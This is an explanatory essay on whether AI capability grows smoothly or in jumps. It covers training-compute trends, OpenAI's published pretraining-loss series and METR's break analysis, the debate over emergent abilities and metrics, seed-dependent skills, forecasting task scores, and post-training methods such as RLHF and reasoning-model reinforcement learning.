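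If a government capped the compute a developer may use to train one model, the next training run could shrink immediately, even if the number of installed chips didn't change. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, unless there is any serious "pacing" of AI.

Some slowdowns in compute growth are foreseeable. Part of the growth in training compute comes from the length of training runs, which has increased by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

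Developers also cannot increase their share of the world's AI chips forever. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total. Continuing to quadruple their compute would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from around a trillion dollars. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

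If growth in training compute fell from 5 times a year to 2.5 and everything else carried on as before, capability would improve about a fifth more slowly. This rough estimate uses Ho and colleagues' figures of 0.55 units of capability a year for the best models and 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in training compute. The direct contribution of compute would drop from about 0.27 units a year to 0.16, which would reduce total progress from 0.55 units a year to about 0.43.

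But the rest of the progress also needs compute, since researchers test new algorithms by running experiments. If that part slowed in the same proportion, total progress would be about 43% slower. The range of a fifth to two fifths is only a guide, because the gain from compute is uncertain. In either case capability would keep growing, but more slowly. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect progress to stop, because chips would continue to improve and companies can do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

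### Moving machines to one training run

The limits of chip production, power and building time do not apply to machines that a company already has. Suppose a developer uses 10% of its fleet for its largest training run, and for the next one uses 50% for the same number of weeks. The new run is five times as large, though the developer has not bought a single chip. At a normal growth rate of 4.5 times a year, a fivefold increase takes

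ln 5 / ln 4.5 ≈ 1.07 years

or about thirteen months. The developer gets all of it in one step. By Ho and colleagues' averages, a fivefold increase in compute adds about 0.27 units of capability, which would make the tasks a model can complete about 2.7 times as long.

The percentages are illustrative, but a real fleet could support a training run several times larger than the largest known. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40% of that, a tenth of the fleet would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in three months, roughly as many as xAI used to train Grok 4, the largest known run on Epoch AI's list. Half the fleet would perform five times as many in the same time.

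Developers also do not normally devote most of their machines to the final training run. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers. The rest went to research and training, and most of that was probably for experiments, if the company kept to its 2024 pattern. All the final runs together would then have used less than a quarter of its compute.

Chips in distant buildings are harder to use together, so a developer may be unable to use half its chips in one run. But some sites hold a large share of a developer's chips. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had around 500,000 H100 equivalents at one campus in Indiana, about 40% of Epoch AI's central estimate for the whole company.

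The main obstacle to moving more machines to a training run is that a developer has to take them from its researchers or its customers, and in 2026 customers were waiting to pay for them. This gives some support to AI Impacts' argument that developers will already be using a lot of hardware if more of it would bring outsized gains. A small share of compute for the final run suggests that developers expect to gain more from experiments and sales, but they could quickly change their minds if a new method made very large runs more rewarding.

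A developer that raises the share of its compute used for its largest run from 10% to 50% can at most double that share again. After that, its largest run can grow only as fast as its total compute, unless it trains for longer. The result is a one-time jump that leaves the long-run trend unchanged. Todd raises the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was trained with an unusually large increase in compute of this kind, and notes that such an increase brings future capability forward at a rate the developer cannot sustain.

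A company can also gain compute by renting it from another company. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for its own use. It held about 300,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter the size of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The deal let Anthropic expand without waiting two years for a new building, but it did not change the world's total compute.

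Total compute is therefore smoother than the compute in any one training run. The total combines the decisions of many buyers and suppliers, and it can grow only as fast as factories and builders allow. The size of a single run depends largely on how one company chooses to use its compute. Epoch AI's steady trend for the largest runs could still include jumps in individual runs, because one model arriving a year early barely changes the slope of a line that has risen 10,000-fold. Public estimates for the newest models are also sparse.

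The argument about capability depends on smooth growth in the compute used for single training runs, because each model is pretrained in one run and the third premise is about what a little more of that compute adds. Total compute, which grows more smoothly, matters for later steps because it limits how many copies of a model companies can run and how many experiments researchers can do.

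## Pretraining loss at OpenAI from 2022 to 2026

Pretraining loss is the output that depends most directly on compute, so it should be the most likely to change steadily when inputs do. Leading developers rarely publish their models' losses, but in November 2026 OpenAI published Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of 13 base models (models that have finished pretraining but had no post-training), going back to GPT-3.5.

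Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a good predictor of text, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can better understand and monitor their models.

OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token (a word or piece of a word), as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token. The table shows this probability for each loss listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*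 (overfeed.news, 2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A 2026 model with major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The loss fell unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference on the chart between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and was lower still for a model OpenAI had not released.

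### METR's two-segment fit

Two days after OpenAI published the data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so the steep second line does not depend on it.

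The second line falls by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken more than five years, so by this measure OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its old trend.

The figure of 7.1 is much less certain than it looks. The fit estimates four parameters (a starting level, two slopes and a break date) from only 13 models, fewer than ten of which came after the break. The ratio is also sensitive to the first slope because that slope is so small. If it were 0.03 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about 5. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

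Loss also fell less steadily than the first line suggests. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took at most about fifteen months. That is at least 0.06 a year, nearly three times the slope of the line. Loss then changed little for almost three years. If it had kept falling by 0.06 a year after GPT-4, it would have reached about 0.69 by November 2026, lower than the 0.76 in the table. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, but the comparison shows that the apparent lead depends heavily on the flat years before it.

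OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a larger model, in early 2025. Its loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out after the break, so an analyst who counted only record lows would place part of the fall in 2025.

### Doubts about the measurement

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

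OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the loss figures for the change. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden some progress during the flat years after GPT-4. It could not have produced the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

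Another objection is that developers now train their models on more code, so a test on code makes recent models look better than they are. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others. This makes it less likely that results on code are badly misleading, though OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than other developers did.

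### Why a scaling law allows a break over time

The slope can change suddenly even if the scaling law, the smooth formula that relates loss to compute, still holds. The formula gives the loss that a developer would get from each amount of compute with a fixed recipe, meaning the same kind of data, model design and training method. A company's loss over time also depends on when it decides to use more compute and when it changes the recipe.

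Suppose that a hypothetical developer's models follow the law exactly. The developer uses the same amount of compute for its main training run in 2023, 2024 and 2025, then increases that amount fivefold twice in 2026. Its loss is flat for three years and then drops sharply when plotted against date, but all the models lie on one smooth curve when plotted against compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's data plotted against compute.

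The law also gives the speed at which the loss falls:

fall per year = α × reducible loss × annual growth in ln C

where C is effective compute. At similar levels of loss, then, a fall seven times as fast requires the logarithm of effective compute to grow seven times as fast. If the old slope had come from the usual fivefold annual growth in compute, the new one would need growth of 5^7, or about 78,000-fold a year. No company can buy chips at anything like that rate. So if the measurements are sound, OpenAI was getting unusually little out of pretraining before 2026, or it greatly improved its recipe in 2026, or both.

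A better recipe lets a developer reach a lower loss with the same compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated the gains by training small models on every combination of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by another factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years. They compared benchmark scores because losses can't be compared fairly between models trained on different data. OpenAI's loss series has the same problem if the company changed its training data during the period.

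Poor training can also put a developer's loss above the curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how large a step the model takes at each update. With only four combinations of settings for each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one clearly, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. Their models were tiny, with at most 268 million parameters, and they found that larger models are less sensitive to these settings. But their results show that the law describes the best loss a developer could get, which can be lower than the losses in a company's record.

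### Two years of delayed progress

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an unexciting explanation for the break. gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. The company could then apply two years of ordinary research all at once, along with compute that it had not been able to use well.

The main evidence is a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw infers from labels on OpenAI's chart that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time to scale up again, perhaps with overlapping runs.

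gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. The criticism is fair, since a stall would explain the flat years as well as the fall that ended them. It needs some qualification, because GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI did manage to train at least one larger model with a lower loss during that period.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the saved-up progress could have been large enough. If α is 0.05, as before, and the irreducible loss, or floor, is 0.4, then reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute between GPT-4's release and November 2026 would supply a factor of about 370. Better recipes, at the average pace that Patel and Han found, would supply another factor of roughly ten, for a total of about 3,700. On these assumptions,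 ordinary progress over the period would be enough to explain OpenAI's whole fall in loss since GPT-4, even though most of it came in the last year.

The result depends heavily on the loss floor. If the floor were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the same fall would take about 9,000 times the effective compute, which is more than ordinary progress would provide. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki names the unknown floor as one of four weaknesses of loss as a measure.

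On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the loss curve of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not comparable.

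This partly supports gw. If only OpenAI stalled, a company that had not stalled should show a weaker break. But a stall at OpenAI cannot explain any speed-up at Anthropic. If that speed-up is real, something else contributed, such as more compute, better recipes or help from AI with the research.

Trend breaks specific to one company have already appeared in OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The leading company's scores set the trend line for the whole industry, so a change at that company can look like a change across the field.

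### What the next models could show

If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its old research and spare compute. The rate may not drop all the way back to 0.022 a year, because the flat years were abnormal under gw's explanation. If OpenAI's research has instead become permanently faster, the loss should keep falling by about 0.156 a year. It would then go from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 in about five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the old rate of 0.022.

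Pachocki expects progress to come in bursts, and writes that another avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. A second burst so soon after the first would look much like a lasting trend break, which makes the next few models harder to interpret. Some slowing is likely either way, because under the scaling law each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

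OpenAI could settle much of this without waiting for new models. Each model's training compute would show how much of the fall in loss came from scale. Training small models with the 2023 and 2026 recipes, using equal compute, would show how much came from the recipe. The losses of failed or unreleased models from 2024 and 2025 would directly test the claim of a stall, and losses on other kinds of text would show whether the code sample exaggerates the change.

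### A break in loss without a break in capability

OpenAI's models became far more capable while their pretraining loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model trained to reason at length. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

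The reverse happened in 2026. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index did. Three METR researchers offer a possible explanation. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning before an answer, and that improving this skill can raise test scores while the loss barely changes. They also suggest that the balance between this source of progress and pretraining has shifted over time at OpenAI. If they are right, the trend in test scores can look smooth even when the speed of pretraining progress changes a lot.

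An index that averages many tests may still not show what changes at a particular loss. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to the chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

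## Arithmetic and other abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Multi-digit addition is a well-documented example of an ability that appeared late while the loss fell steadily. The example comes from GPT-3, a family of eight models that OpenAI described in 2020, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the GPT-3 models, includes a test of 2,000 three-digit sums such as 556 plus 497. Each prompt contained 50 solved examples, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. The six smallest models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, all scored below 1%. The next one, with 13 billion, scored 8.4%, and the largest scored 80.4%.

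The largest model had evidently learned to add. OpenAI found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training data, and some of the model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, were errors of calculation rather than memory.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly as GPT-3 models grew, both for arithmetic and for a simple factual question. But it also describes what look like stages of learning. When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger models favoured George Washington for both questions, and only even larger ones got both right.

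The rise from 8% to 80% is also less sudden than it looks, because OpenAI trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The largest model took about 13 times as much compute as the one before it, which is about 19 months of progress at the usual fivefold growth in compute a year. A developer who had trained a few models in between would probably have seen some intermediate scores.

### The 2022 list of emergent abilities

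*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected more than twenty cases like this one. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Scores typically stay close to random guessing over a wide range of compute and then climb well above that level.

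One of their cases shows that such a flat line can mislead experts. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times GPT-3's compute, and PaLM scored above chance.

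The amount of training compute at which an ability appears depends on the model family and, even more, on the training method. GPT-3 models began to manage the arithmetic test at about 2 × 10^22 operations, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. When researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps, eight-digit addition improved in models with as few as 40 million parameters. Those models had used less than a two-hundredth of the compute that GPT-3 needed for three-digit addition.

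Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their list, that a test with no partial credit can hide gradual gains. They noted that on six of their tasks the loss improved among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option.

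### How a steady gain becomes a sudden one

Suppose an answer needs r correct steps, and the model gets each step right with probability q. If the steps are independent, the probability of getting the first two right is q × q, and the probability of getting all of them right is

score = q^r

| Chance of getting each step right | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | about 0 |
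| 70% | 34% | 3% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

With ten steps, raising q from 50% to 70% raises the score by only three points, which a small test could easily miss. Raising q from 70% to 90% adds 32 points, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 55. For small changes, a 1% rise in q raises the score by about r%, so the steepness of this link in the chain from inputs to results equals r, the number of steps.

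If each step is one token, then q = e^(−loss), and the formula gives a score of e^(−r × loss). The score can therefore stay near zero for a long time before it visibly rises, even if the loss falls smoothly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this mechanism in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to argue that many emergent abilities come from the researcher's choice of metric. They rescored GPT-3 models' answers to four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication problems by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct an answer, and the sharp rise became gradual. They also generated more test problems, because a model that is right once in a thousand times will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. On the larger tests, even the small models did better than chance.

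They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability and none otherwise. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. They showed the effect of metric choice more directly by deliberately producing "emergent" abilities in image models. Larger networks classified handwritten characters steadily better, but the improvement looked sudden when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

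Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that real emergent abilities are impossible, and researchers have not settled the matter since. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

### How much the formula explains in GPT-3

The re-scored arithmetic results are weaker evidence of smooth improvement than they may seem. Schaeffer and colleagues could query only four sizes of GPT-3, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and almost any rising series of four points looks smooth.

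Inverting the formula gives an estimate of per-digit accuracy for each of the eight model sizes in OpenAI's original results. If a three-digit sum takes three independent steps, the chance of getting each digit right is the cube root of the score.

| Parameters | Score on three-digit addition | Implied chance per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 11% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 18% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 20% |
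| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

This calculation is rough because about half the sums have four digits and carrying links one digit to the next. Still, the chance per digit in the right-hand column rises unevenly. It went up by 10 percentage points while the models grew more than fiftyfold, then by 23 points when they roughly doubled in size. So exact scoring exaggerates the jump but does not explain all of it.

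Comparing losses leads to the same conclusion. On these assumptions, the loss per digit fell by about 91% between the last two models. With the scaling-law exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a 13-fold increase in compute would cut the reducible pretraining loss by only 12%. Loss on arithmetic must therefore have fallen much faster than loss on text in general. Sums make up a tiny part of the training text, so rapid improvement on them would barely change the average loss.

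### When a wrong digit spoils the answer

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys the dispute over emergence, including whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks sudden on an all-or-nothing metric but gradual on a finer one. For people who use the answers, the all-or-nothing metric is often the right one. If one digit of an invoice total is wrong, the recipient gains nothing from the other digits being correct. The same goes for a program that won't run or a proof with a false step. In such cases, gradual improvement causes a real jump in usefulness.

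A model's usefulness depends heavily, though, on whether anyone can easily check its work. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 70% of the time, and so completes the task in 3% of attempts. If a user can recognise a correct result and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 94% of the time. If the user can check each step and allow one retry per step, the chance of getting each step right rises to 91% and the chance of finishing to 39%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true gains would be smaller. But easy checking still makes a weak model useful earlier, and makes its usefulness rise more gradually as the model improves.

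Finer metrics can also give warning. A developer who tracks only whole answers sees no improvement until the score starts to rise, whereas one who tracks the probability of each digit may see the rise coming. Fermi got his warning this way because he knew from theory which quantity to plot. Nobody has such a theory for most abilities of language models, and Wei and colleagues found that they could not use the smooth improvement in loss to predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply.

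### Abilities that begin at a particular loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that some jumps remain when the metric is continuous. It compares models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, models score no better than chance until their loss falls below a threshold, and then they improve. The threshold is about the same for models of different sizes. The 2025 survey lists the tasks with such thresholds: the broad exams MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese), and a set of school mathematics problems in both languages.

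The 2024 paper also criticises the continuous metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice tests. One is the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better. On a test with four options, a model that has learned nothing about the questions averages 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on option A, but 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore mean only that models have become less overconfident, while the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones still appears abruptly.

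A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studies models trained on an artificial task that requires recalling and continuing sequences from earlier in the input. Larger models acquired each skill after fewer training examples than smaller ones, but models of all sizes acquired it at about the same loss. They began to continue a recalled sequence at a loss of slightly over 0.1, and to make the first prediction after a recall at about 0.065.

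Loss thresholds would make abrupt changes predictable once found, but a threshold found in one developer's models may not apply to another's. Lourie and colleagues report that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they were trained on the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. This no longer holds when the training data differ. The link that Pachocki reports between a loss of about 0.76 and groundbreaking mathematics therefore applies to OpenAI's models and gives little guidance about other developers' models.

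### Training runs that differ only by chance

A model starts training as a set of random numbers, which depend on a value called the seed. Two models with the same size, data and compute but different seeds usually end with similar losses, but their abilities on some tasks can be very different.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tests this on two small Alibaba models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. To avoid the cost of training from scratch, the researchers reset only the upper layer of each model to random values, then continued training on mixtures of web text and exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. The exam scores fell into distinct clusters instead of spreading around one average.

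The q^r formula alone would not produce this pattern. If q varied evenly between 85% and 95% across seeds, scores on a ten-step task would be spread across the whole range from 20% to 60%. A gap in the middle suggests that some runs acquired a component of the skill that others lacked.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) identifies such a component. It uses Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Performance on a task rose abruptly when a model learned an attention pattern that the task depends on, which means it learned to use particular earlier words when predicting the next one. Models of the same size tended either to solve a task reliably or to fail completely, and larger models were more likely to succeed.

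This explains how average scores can rise smoothly with size even though individual models' scores jump. Suppose that a model scores 25% on a test by guessing and 60% if its training run succeeds, and that the share of successful runs rises with size from 10% to 50% to 90%. The average score then rises gradually from 28.5% to 42.5% to 56.5%, but no model scores 42.5%. A company that can afford only one run at its largest size sees either 25% or 60%, and even a perfect forecast could give it only the odds of each. It is unknown whether this happens in the largest models, because the experiments used models hundreds of times smaller and nobody trains a leading model 80 times.

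The total loss can stay smooth for a similar reason. Eric Michaud and colleagues propose that language consists of a great many separate skills, and Schaeffer and colleagues say this could produce real emergence. If there were 10,000 equally important skills and a model learned each one suddenly, each would remove only a ten-thousandth of the reducible loss. But a task that needs five particular skills would become possible only when the model learned the last of them.

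### Forecasts of task scores from compute

If abrupt gains are common, forecasts of individual test scores should often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. A simple curve linking the score to pretraining loss fit closely for 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped late, were too noisy to follow, or had no trend.

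Only the late jumps are sudden gains in ability, and some of the other failures come from how researchers run the tests. On one set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer options. A reading test showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too close together, and the trend became clearer in a study with a wider range of losses. The 39% is therefore a better measure of how unreliable forecasting was in practice than of how often abilities appear abruptly.

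Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success at Apple. They predicted scores directly from compute with the formula

−ln(score) = A / C^α

where C is training compute and researchers estimate A and α separately for each test. This is the q^r mechanism in another form. If the score is e^(−r × loss) and the loss on the answer shrinks as a power of compute, then −ln(score) shrinks as the same power, and r becomes part of A. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero.

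They fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, which is about 14 months of growth at the usual pace. The average error over 12 tests was 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on multi-step school mathematics problems.

The fit left out every model that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. The method can therefore predict how an ability will grow once it has begun, but not when it will begin.

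GPT-3's addition scores illustrate the limit. Suppose that −ln(score) falls as a power of model size, which rises in step with compute in this family. The trend from the smallest model to the one with 6.7 billion parameters predicts a score of about 3% for the largest model. The trend from the 6.7-billion model to the 13-billion model predicts 82%, close to the actual 80.4%. Part of that agreement is luck, because the second forecast uses only two models, but Fermi's forecasts also became accurate only near the threshold. A researcher following Apple's five-point rule would have had only one usable model before the largest, which is too few to draw a trend.

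### Averages over many tasks

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) compares single abilities to daily weather and broad averages to the seasons, which are much easier to predict. If 50 abilities each go from 0 to 100% in a single step, at evenly spaced times over five years, their average rises by 20 points a year in steps of two points. An index such as ECI can therefore rise steadily even if many of the abilities it covers appear abruptly. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI similarly forecast GPT-4's average result on a coding test from models with a thousandth of the compute, although scores on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew.

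Averaging smooths out jumps only if they come at different times. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to mathematics, yet Wei and colleagues found that models trained with about 10^22 operations or less did no better than guessing when scores were averaged across all of them. Models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better. This is probably because every subject relies on a shared skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* points out that a model must give its answer in the required format as well as know the subject, and attributes the sudden rise to the format. A model that cannot match its answer to the letters A to D will fail in both law and mathematics. Once it learns to do so, its scores can rise together in all the subjects it already knows something about.

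The scores that developers can reach after post-training follow compute more regularly than the scores of base models do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected results for about 7,000 models and estimated, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. That score rose consistently with compute, even though base models with more compute often scored lower than those with less.

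They also fitted the limit to one period's models and checked it against those released in the next. On four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the limit's coverage was within two percentage points of the intended level. These checks used only models within the earlier models' range of compute, so they did not test whether something new would appear at a larger scale. On difficult mathematics problems, the limit kept rising from one period to the next. Developers were getting higher scores from the same amount of pretraining compute, so a forecast based on compute alone would have been too low.

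## The reasoning models of 2024 and other gains from post-training

If post-training can raise scores without new pretraining, steady growth in pretraining compute doesn't guarantee steady progress, because a new post-training method might produce a large, sudden gain. OpenAI had two early successes with post-training, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, before it released the first reasoning models in 2024.

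### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, not to follow a user's instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers tuned it in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the tuned model answered new prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

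OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The larger model had taken roughly 135 times as much compute to pretrain, or about three years of growth at the usual fivefold annual pace. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain it.

InstructGPT improved more in usefulness than in test scores. The contractors judged answers to prompts like those OpenAI's customers sent, which mostly asked for open-ended writing. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation.

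ChatGPT brought a similar gain. OpenAI fine-tuned it from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022, using the same methods as for InstructGPT but adding conversations to the training data (OpenAI, 2022). It then offered the result free in a simple chat window. A rush of investment followed, though ChatGPT had not required a new pretraining run. Epoch AI's capabilities index scores a GPT-3.5 model from March 2022 at about 119 and a version from November 2023 at about 117, both with wide margins of error. So the model line became very popular without any clear gain in measured capability. Popularity is an imperfect guide to usefulness, though, since people also try a product because others are talking about it.

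### How developers train a model to reason

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, as it had InstructGPT, but on problems whose answers a computer can check.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek described its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model, R1-Zero, learned without any human examples of reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), fixed rules determined the rewards. A program compared the model's answer with the known one or ran the model's code, and also checked the format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and later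 added a round of training on human preferences.

In a common form of this training, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the basic quantity, called the advantage:

advantage of attempt i = r_i − average reward of all the attempts

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the four correct ones each earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

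The training therefore has a threshold of its own. If a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. That share rises to 15% at one success in a hundred and 81% at one in ten. Once some attempts succeed, training raises the success rate, which gives the model more to learn from. A modest improvement in pretraining could thus allow the model to learn a whole class of problems, although developers can soften the effect by starting with easier ones.

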